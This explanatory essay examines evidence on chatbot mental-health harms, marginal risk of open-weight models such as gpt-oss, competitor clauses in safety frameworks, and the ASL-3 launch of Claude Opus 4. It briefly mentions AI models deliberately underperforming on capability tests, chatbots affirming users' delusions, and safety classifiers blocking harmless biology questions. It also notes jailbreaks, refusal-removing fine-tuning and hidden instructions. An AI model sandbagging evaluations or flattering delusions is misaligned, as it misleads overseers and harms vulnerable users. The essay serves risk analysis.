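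To judge whether the deployment does more harm than good, we would need to know how many users the chatbot makes worse and how many it helps. OpenAI instead estimated how many users discuss a crisis with it. That estimate leaves out people in crisis who never mention it to the chatbot. It can also miss people who are harmed in other conversations, for example if a delusion grows out of harmless-looking conversations about physics. Suppose, with invented figures, that ChatGPT makes 1% of the 1.2 million suicidal users worse and helps 3%. It then harms 12,000 people and helps 36,000. If the percentages were reversed, OpenAI's estimate would still be 1.2 million.

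### Rare events and false alarms

Even the count of conversations is uncertain, because OpenAI relies on an automated system to find them. Two figures describe such a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and specificity is the share of all other conversations it leaves unflagged.

Suppose that one user in 100,000 is in a certain kind of crisis, and that a detector has 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Ten million users include 100 true cases, of which the detector flags 99. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 users, which is 99,999 people. Only 99 of the 100,098 flagged users, or about 0.1%, are true cases. In general, for a base rate p, sensitivity s and specificity c,

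share of flagged users who are true cases = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

With a base rate of 0.15%, the same detector would be right about 13% of the people it flagged.

Anyone who estimated the base rate in the first example by counting flags would conclude that 1% of users were in crisis, a thousand times the true figure. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct the estimate. If the detector flags a share f of users, the true rate is

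p = (f − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose a detector with 99% sensitivity flags 0.15% of users. If its specificity is 99.99%, the true rate is 0.14%. If its specificity is 99.9%, the true rate is 0.05%. At 99.85%, false alarms would account for every flag. Missed cases mean the true rate is higher. With a specificity of 99.99% but a sensitivity of 50%, it would be 0.28%.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, saying it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish the detector's error rates with its estimates or say whether it had corrected for them, so the true shares could be well above or below the published ones. Someone who sends hundreds of messages a week also gives the detector hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Clinicians could check a sample of flagged conversations to see how many show a real crisis. Missed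 cases are harder to find, because clinicians would have to read a very large number of unflagged conversations to find a few.

### Evidence on cause

Randomized trials give the best available evidence of how chatbots affect people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warm and personal for some participants and cold and formal for others. Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Participants assigned to talk about emotional subjects ended up slightly worse off than those assigned to talk about politics,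 by 0.06 standard deviations.

The trial did find a possible sign of dependency. Some participants grew sadder about parting from the model even as they liked it less. For every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and because the trial compared two kinds of chatbot, it does not show what would have happened without one. With 2,028 participants, the trial would also probably miss a harm as rare as one psychotic episode per 10,000 users.

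Surveys can reach more people, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in their results. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. That could mean AI use makes people depressed, or that depressed people use AI more. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by following people over time and weighting the data to imitate a randomized trial. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than others at follow-up, with an interval from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. In remarks quoted by HMP Global Learning Network in *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, the researchers suggest that the earlier associations may have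 come from other differences between users and non-users.

That is good evidence against a large average effect, although only 3,109 of the 19,099 original participants returned for the follow-up. It provides little evidence about severe harm to a few users. If AI use raised the score of one user in 1,000 by 15 points, enough to take someone from good health to serious depression, the average would rise by only 0.015 points.

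Heavy users of companion chatbots may be at greater risk. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because these users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey, and people whose friendships were already failing may have been more likely to keep using the service.

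Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can help. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten studies with 1,301 participants and finds that therapy chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate improvement, but did not reduce anxiety. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, a smaller trial among patients waiting for therapy in London, found nearly identical changes in depression with and without the chatbot Wysa. These programs were built for mental-health support, so the results may not apply to general-purpose chatbots, and a program that relieves mild depression may still fail someone who is suicidal.

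For people who already have a serious mental illness, much of the evidence comes from medical records. Danish researchers searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found them in the notes of 126 patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes of 38 of these patients described chatbot use that might have made their illness worse, most often by feeding delusions, and the notes of 32 described apparently constructive use, such as companionship or talking through problems.

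Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, but this is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, so they probably missed cases. The researchers also could not know how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot, and said the notes did not prove causation. Nevertheless, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, classifies the events as harm that chatbot use directly caused.

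### What individual cases can show

Case reports describe single patients in more detail. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Drugs had set off his mania, so the chatbot was at most a contributing cause. Other cases are similarly complicated. The 13-year-old girl in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers, but when she arrived at hospital she also had a fever, was confused and had not slept for a week. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose doctors had diagnosed psychosis before his chatbot use escalated. The chatbot could have hindered his recovery,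 but it is unlikely to have started his illness.

Such reports make a causal path believable. A user voices a delusion, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain and stops listening to relatives or doctors. Tests support the second step. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports that researchers found ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to prompts that suggest psychosis. But neither the tests nor the case reports can show how often real users go through all three steps, because researchers choose the prompts and doctors write up unusual patients.

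Lawsuits have the same limitation, but they can provide better evidence about a particular death. A court can obtain the full conversations, establish what the chatbot told the person and when, and hear evidence about other causes. By October 2026, families had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The article also cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting in 2025 that followed long conversations with ChatGPT.

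The true number of deaths to which ChatGPT contributed could be lower than such counts, because some of these people might have died anyway, or higher, because many families never see the conversations. The woman in NPR's report, who was 29, had hidden her suicidal thoughts from her parents, her best friend and her therapist. Her parents did not learn that she had confided in ChatGPT until months after her death, when the friend asked to look at her laptop.

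### Safeguards before rates

Individual cases seem to have influenced decisions on safeguards more than any estimate of how often chatbots cause harm. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, while the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide were suing it. Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025) reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had also warned the company to protect young users better. California passed a law on companion chatbots that October, after bereaved parents campaigned for it. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks. From 2027, operators must also report how often they refer users to crisis services, which will provide another count of people in crisis but won't show how many people chatbots have harmed.

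OpenAI also retrained its default model with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It says the new version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 91% of the time on a deliberately difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. These figures measure the quality of the answers, not whether users were better off. Quality is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

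OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o altogether. Digital Trends reports that in OpenAI's tests of long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Researchers in New York and London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. When a safer replacement is available with little downside, a company can justify the switch without knowing how many people the old model harmed. The switch may still harm some users. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of users in distress after companies changed their AI companions.

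Age limits rest on similarly incomplete evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts sensitive conversations for users it believes to be under 18. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports the company's finding that teenagers stopped or took a break within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how many would have stopped anyway. The non-profit Common Sense Media tested the service with more than a dozen accounts and found that alerts to parents about suicidal conversations often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active. The test shows that the alerts can fail, but it used too few accounts to estimate how often they do.

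Some people think governments should act without waiting for better figures. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the Danish study, argues that it is too risky to let companies decide for themselves whether their chatbots are safe, and points out that countries took about 20 years to start regulating social media. His records cannot show how common the harm is, but they identify a group of vulnerable people for whom it is plausible and severe, and that can be reason enough for a safeguard with few drawbacks.

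By a rough calculation, a brief safety notice can be worth showing even if it rarely saves a life. Suppose a detector with 99% sensitivity and specificity shows a helpline number to every user it flags. If 0.15% of 800 million users are suicidal, it will flag about 9.2 million people a week, 87% of them wrongly. If each spends ten seconds reading the notice, that takes up about 2.9 years of human time a week. Saving one person with 40 years left to live would make up for almost 14 weeks of notices. At the world suicide rate, about 19,000 out of 800 million people would die by suicide in that time, and the notice would need to prevent only one of those deaths. It would be worth showing even if chatbots had caused none of these crises.

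The same argument is weaker for more intrusive safeguards. An alert to a relative can expose something a user has good reason to hide, so a false alarm does far more harm than the loss of ten seconds. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults in which both automated systems and trained reviewers assess a conversation before the company notifies anyone. A rule that chatbots must refuse to discuss suicide at all would have even greater drawbacks, because some users confide in nobody else. Whether such a rule would save lives depends on how many people the conversations harm and how many they help, and no study has yet measured either number.

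## Open-weight models and the choice of baseline

OpenAI can at least count the conversations people have with ChatGPT, because they take place on its own servers. A company can't do this once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on other computers, so nobody knows how much people use it or how often they misuse it. Arguments over these open-weight models are therefore mostly about how much a release adds to existing dangers, and the answer depends on what one compares the release with.

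### Why release forces a comparison

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. More people can get an open model, adapt it and run it on their own hardware, while the developer can neither monitor its use nor withdraw it. Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in early 2023 under a licence that barred commercial use, and somebody soon leaked them. After Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users easily bypassed its pornography filters.

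Waymo could start with a small fleet and later withdraw its cars from motorways, but a developer cannot limit or recall weights once it has published them. If it wrongly delays a release, it can correct the mistake a month later, but if it wrongly goes ahead, the copies remain in circulation. This is a good reason to demand more evidence before releasing weights than before opening a service.

The same permanence can also be an argument for release. Earlier open models are still available, so withholding a similar one may prevent little harm. Withholding it would still disadvantage some users, such as a hospital that must keep patients' records on its own computers, or researchers who need the weights to study how a model works. The baseline for an open-weight model can change whenever a competitor publishes a better model, whereas human driving, the baseline for driverless taxis, changes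 slowly.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues apply the idea of marginal risk to deliberate misuse, using closed models or older technology, such as web search, as the baseline. They adapted their six-step framework from threat analysis in computer security. The table summarizes how they applied it to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Faking intimate images of real people |
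|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long used automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already produce such images |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Defenders use the same tools and reward people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
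| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Many real victims, and models that users have tailored to one person |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could improve | Defenders can add language models to their own tools | Some models run on a phone, so only the tailored versions and the images are practical targets |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | Published models will stay in use even if later ones are safer |

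They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and considerable risk in the second. Nobody can recall the models in either case, so irreversibility alone does not determine how much harm a release adds. The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024 and depends on the assumption in the last row. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers over defenders, at least in the short term. If so, repeating the six steps today could give a different answer.

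Kapoor and colleagues also used the framework to examine seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in all but one, a study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The incomplete studies often lacked a baseline comparison. A 2023 study of biological weapons described a clear threat, an untrained person obtaining a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, but did not compare the model's help with information already on the internet. It also gave no evidence that the safeguards on closed models would stop such a person. A study of disinformation showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but not that cheaper writing makes it more effective. Propagandists also have to maintain convincing accounts and avoid moderators, which probably costs more than the writing.

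These gaps do not show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study may still be sound within its scope. It establishes a plausible causal path to harm without showing how much an open model changes the probability of that harm. Their own framework does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

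### The testing of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two main questions about the larger model before release. The first was whether malicious people could train it further until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. High is a capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards under the company's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The first question concerns the model's ability regardless of what competitors have released, while the second concerns marginal risk, the risk the model adds to that of existing open models.

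In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied what attackers could do with gpt-oss. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the released version of a model refused dangerous requests, which is weak evidence about the risks of open weights because users can train a model to stop refusing. The team assumed skilled attackers who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They then made versions of gpt-oss that no longer refused and were as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and kept these versions private.

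In OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss did slightly better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the modified model performed about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with web browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model scored below o3, and no model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

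The comparison with other open models was less clear. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model in biology, though often by a small margin. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body, concluded that even the modified model did not reach High, and the company released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

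This comparison probably overstated the danger of gpt-oss in one respect. The team gave it special training but did not do the same for the competing open models, so their worst-case abilities were probably closer to its own than the scores suggest. The comparison may also have understated the danger in other respects, because the training data were limited, the tools were simple, and a determined attacker might get more out of the model. Some results were also uncertain by several percentage points. The choice of o3 as the baseline matters too, because it was not the most capable system OpenAI offered. By July 2025 OpenAI was treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry.

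More basically, test scores don't measure the probability of harm. If the number of people attempting an attack stays the same, the harm a release adds depends on how much it raises their chance of success. A model that scores three points higher on a biology test might not raise that chance at all if would-be attackers usually fail in the laboratory, but it might raise it considerably if it supplies the one thing they lack. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for important steps in an attack, and the study did not estimate how many people would attempt an attack.

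The decision was nevertheless reasonable on this evidence, because the answers to both questions favoured release. The decision would have been harder if gpt-oss had reached High when several open models already had, because the marginal risk could have been small even though the absolute risk was serious. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could reach dangerous levels without any single large step.

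### How small increases add up

A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. Under this baseline, one would compare gpt-oss with textbooks and search engines. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so one would compare gpt-oss with models such as R1. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which baseline they use.

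Suppose that a serious harm has a 1% chance of happening in a year, and that developers then release ten open models in succession, each of which adds 10% to the risk left by the last. After k releases, the yearly risk is

R = 1% × 1.1^k.

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added by this release | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 percentage points | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61% | 0.15 percentage points | 61% |
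| 8th | 2.14% | 0.19 percentage points | 114% |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 percentage points | 159% |

The total risk rises about 2.6-fold, although each developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as minor. A rule that permits any release adding less than 0.25 percentage points would allow all ten. A limit of 2% on the total would stop the eighth, which would bring the total to 2.14%. Its developer might correctly object that the seventh model added nearly as much risk, but that would not make the total any safer.

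Whether such a rise matters depends on the starting level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. If the probability of harm in the example had started at one in a billion, ten releases would raise it to 2.6 in a billion. The example also assumes that every model adds to the risk. If the ten models were equally capable, those after the first might add almost nothing. Better defences could also lower the risk between releases.

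A post-AI baseline is right for predicting what one more release will change, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. If the yearly risk has already reached 2.59%, refusing to release a harmless duplicate will not reduce it. A pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether AI as a whole has made the danger unacceptable and whether society needs new defences. However, the post-AI comparison usually leaves out the fact that each new model becomes part of the next developer's baseline. If the first release in the example makes the other nine seem acceptable, its effect is larger than 0.10 percentage points.

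The baseline can also determine which dangers a company examines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks that AI increases beyond those existing tools already pose. If those tools include last year's AI models, a framework could stop covering a danger because AI has already made it common. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone noticing. Companies can partly address this by reporting both absolute and marginal risk, as Anthropic does in some of its later reports.

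### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some companies have said that they might weaken their own safeguards because of a competitor's model. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models in judging marginal risk.

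Anthropic's policy at the time let it lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act. OpenAI's policy set stricter conditions for a similar change, requiring the company to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon referred more generally to tools already available.

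Meta's policy treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Oddly, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, because the attack could still happen with the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar legal problem, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable.

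These clauses were current as of October 2025, but companies often revise them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, quotes a framework that originally ruled out releasing a high-risk model externally. A later version permits deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

The argument for such clauses is sensible. If a malicious person can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on another model may prevent no attacks. They still cost money and may block legitimate requests, such as a biologist's question about a virus. Relaxing them would then restore a lost benefit without adding harm. Williams and colleagues accept that this reasoning is intuitively appealing, but show that it holds only if the attacker knows about the other model and can easily switch to it, and if the two models are no more useful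 together than separately.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose a careless chatbot has a million users and gives ten of them advice that leads to serious injury. If a competitor with 100 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, we should expect about 1,000 more injuries. The careless chatbot would not have caused those injuries anyway, because the competitor's users are different people.

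Risks from the models' own behaviour, such as escaping human control, may also add up. If the existing risk is B, and another developer independently brings a risk of p, the new developer adds

p × (1 − B).

If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second adds 0.99 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as if it were the only one. A developer's contribution looks small only when catastrophe is already likely. If each developer's chance is instead 80%, two produce a combined risk of 96%, and a third adds only 3.2 points. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical biological laboratory with a 1% monthly chance of causing a pandemic, and objects to judging it only by what it adds to the danger from others. The objection is fair, but a correct calculation of marginal risk would also show that the laboratory is unacceptably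 dangerous, because the risk from other careless laboratories hardly reduces the risk it adds.

Companies may also misjudge their competitors. To use one of these clauses properly, a company has to establish what the competitor's model can do, whether that model's safeguards are really weaker, and whether relaxing the company's own safeguards would increase the total risk. Developers struggle to measure their own models' abilities, and competitors may keep their safeguards secret. Competitive pressure also encourages companies to overrate a competitor's model or underrate its safeguards, since either error would allow them to relax their own safeguards and save money. The case for relaxing safeguards is stronger when the other model is open-weight, because anyone can test it.

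Even accurate judgements can start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay above the competitor sets a minimum standard, but that minimum depends on the competitor. The danger is greater if companies also count models they expect competitors to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects recklessness from the others. Anthropic's clause came close to counting expected models by including developers about to pass a threshold. Clauses limited to misuse of publicly available models would keep most of the benefit and avoid excusing harms that grow with the number of users.

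### The gap between open and closed models

Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind the best closed ones. The gap is smaller on some tasks. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, the model achieved the best results on tests of searching and browsing the web.

The gap between closed and open models affects how much risk a release adds. When only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can monitor users and block suspicious accounts. The first open model with the same ability removes that protection, so its marginal risk can be large even though the ability is not new. A second such model adds much less risk, and the safeguards on closed models then prevent less harm. In July 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. If open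 models were six to twelve months behind in biology as well, they would have reached similar ability between January and July 2026. The same open model could therefore have added serious risk if released in 2025, but little if released a year later.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese open-model developer Z.AI, proposes basing scrutiny on how an open release compares with the best closed models. Open releases that exceed those models would get the most intensive testing, along with outside audits and continued monitoring. Those at the same level would get standard tests, and those well below it would get lighter checks. The framework also sets lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because users can remove an open model's safeguards.

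Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more people access, including through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer some evidence from real use while it can still stop the release, although a limited trial can easily miss rare misuse.

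The frontier moves, so if checks depend on a model's distance from it, a model that is always a year behind would always qualify for lighter ones, even if last year's best models were dangerous. Tse and colleagues partly address this by asking developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases. They also make the acceptable level of capability depend on society's defences, such as whether DNA synthesis companies screen their orders. It is much easier to justify raising the threshold because these defences have improved than because a competitor has been careless.

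### Comparison without a ground truth

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare systems when nobody knows the correct answers, or ground truth. The method, from Australia's national science agency, is for organizations that want to replace an existing process with AI. Correct answers may be impossible to know, such as what detained defendants would have done on bail. They may also arrive years late, cost too much to establish, or be missing because an organization does not want its staff's decisions checked.

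An organization that already accepts the risk of its existing process only needs to know whether replacing that process adds risk. It can sometimes find this out without measuring the absolute risk of either system. MARIA compares how consistently the systems answer repeated or reworded questions, how well and how quickly they perform, and how they do against each other in games such as trying to change the other's mind. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise, the systems are considered incomparable and more tests are needed.

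In the team's example, two people score each application to an organization from 1 to 5, and a third steps in if their weighted scores differ by more than a point. The team considered replacing one of the two with a language model. The model and the human reviewers each scored consistently, but the model agreed with a human less than two humans agreed with each other. The model saved time but was slightly more sensitive to rewording, might have favoured large suppliers, and could be vulnerable to instructions hidden in the documents. Under MARIA's rule, neither arrangement is better overall. The example covers only the first two of the method's four phases and gives no figures for these findings, so it illustrates the procedure but doesn't show that the procedure leads to good decisions.

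Consistency can also mislead. A reviewer who rejects every application is consistent, and a model that agrees closely with biased reviewers will repeat their bias. Comparison without ground truth works best when both systems handle the same cases, the measures are closely related to the harm, the new system adds no new kind of danger, and people have good reason to accept the old one. The last condition is the hardest to meet for open-weight models. Earlier models remain in the baseline because nobody can recall them, whether or not anyone has found their risk acceptable. OpenAI could not establish that R1 was safe by showing that gpt-oss was little more capable than R1, so it also had to ask whether gpt-oss itself could reach High.

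## Claude Opus 4 and the risk that could not be ruled out

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 after concluding that even the modified version fell short of its High threshold. Three months earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, without ruling out that it could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had not shown that the model was capable of this, but it launched Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model.

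### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to adding stronger safeguards if a model reached certain capability thresholds. A model reaches the threshold at issue here if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

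Until May 2025 all of Anthropic's models ran under AI Safety Level 2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting their weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 adds defences against persistent attempts to get round the refusals, and security against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic explained when it launched Opus 4 that it had to move up a level if a model reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This rule-out standard requires safeguards unless the developer can show that a dangerous capability is absent.

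The first version of the policy had relied on predefined tests and a fixed safety margin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its list of changes why the company dropped both in October 2024. Predefined tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and the science of testing was too immature to set the size of the margin. After that, staff had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. They had to match the effort that real adversaries would put into getting dangerous help from the model, and estimate how much later research might improve its performance.

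### What the tests showed

Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, met this standard. But it did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold or cross it. So before it had finished assessing Opus 4, Anthropic decided to launch its next frontier model under Level 3. It wanted to have the safeguards ready before they were needed and to get practice running them.

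Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the results for Opus 4 in words. The model was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including those about acquiring viruses. It was also better at using tools, and it behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic also concluded that Opus 4 did not need the stricter Level 4 protections.

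Anthropic called the decision precautionary and said it might return Opus 4 to Level 2 if further tests were reassuring. But as the company described its policy, unresolved doubt was enough to require Level 3. Anthropic had also planned the move to Level 3 before the results came in, so outsiders could not infer from it how alarming those results were.

The most important new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitor a conversation and block harmful answers as the main model generates them. To build them, Anthropic defined which uses were prohibited, clearly acceptable or in between, then trained the classifiers on artificial conversations of each kind. The classifiers target long exchanges that could guide someone through making a weapon, because experts had advised that these posed most of the danger. They are not meant to block single facts that anyone can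 look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

Anthropic was especially concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past all of a system's defences. It paid outsiders to find them, searched stored conversations for signs of them, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of a discovery. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure computers, so that stealing the model's very large file of weights would take a long time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that these measures met the company's own standard. However, the first classifiers, which were the main defence, covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds the threshold covered.

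### How a rule-out standard treats test results

A model's failure on a test for dangerous capabilities is good evidence that it is safe only if a dangerous model would probably have passed. A dangerous model might fail because the test is harder than a real attack, because the testers wrote poor instructions or gave it no tools, or because it refused to answer or deliberately did badly. Passing an easy test is weak evidence of danger, because harmless models can pass it too.

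Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability. Ninety-eight of them pass an easy test, and so do 450 of the 900 harmless models.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, after thorough testing | 2 | 450 | 0.4% |
| Fails, after careless testing | 40 | 450 | 8% |
| Passes, after thorough testing | 98 | 450 | 18% |

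The second row assumes that testing is careless, so only 60 of the dangerous models show that they can pass. Failing the test then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 8%, which provides little reassurance.

If one model fails the thorough test and its successor passes, the estimated chance of danger is 0.4% for the first model and 18% for the successor. The successor is still probably harmless, but its developer can no longer use this test to argue that it is safe. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Opus 4, although it used more varied tests than a single pass-or-fail one and did not publish a probability.

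Whether 18% is high enough to require safeguards depends on what the safeguards cost. The break-even probability is their yearly cost divided by the yearly harm they would be expected to prevent if the model is dangerous. If they cost 20 million a year and would prevent an expected 1 billion in harm, the break-even probability is 2%. The developer should then add safeguards if the model passes either test, and also if it fails the careless one. Only a failure on the thorough test can justify leaving them out. A rule-out standard therefore gives developers a reason to test well, because weak tests leave them paying for safeguards they may not need.

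### Two errors and who pays for them

A company that follows this rule will sometimes put strict safeguards on a harmless model. The company then pays for extra computing, and the classifiers block questions from users such as vaccine researchers. If a company makes the opposite error and gives a dangerous model only ordinary safeguards, an attack could hurt people, most of whom may never have used the model.

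Researchers can influence the company by complaining or taking their business to a competitor, whereas the possible victims of an attack have less influence because they do not know that they would be the victims. A company that responds mainly to its customers will therefore tend to make its safeguards too weak. It can correct for this by adopting a rule before it knows the test results and before a launch date is at stake.

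Classifiers can still considerably hinder legitimate users. Anthropic expected the first ones to interfere with only a narrow range of requests, and it offered exemptions to organizations it had vetted. The classifiers on a later model, Claude Fable 5, blocked so many harmless questions that the company retrained them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the new version triggers on far fewer benign biology requests while still generally catching harmful research. Without error rates for both benign and harmful requests, outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the company gave up.

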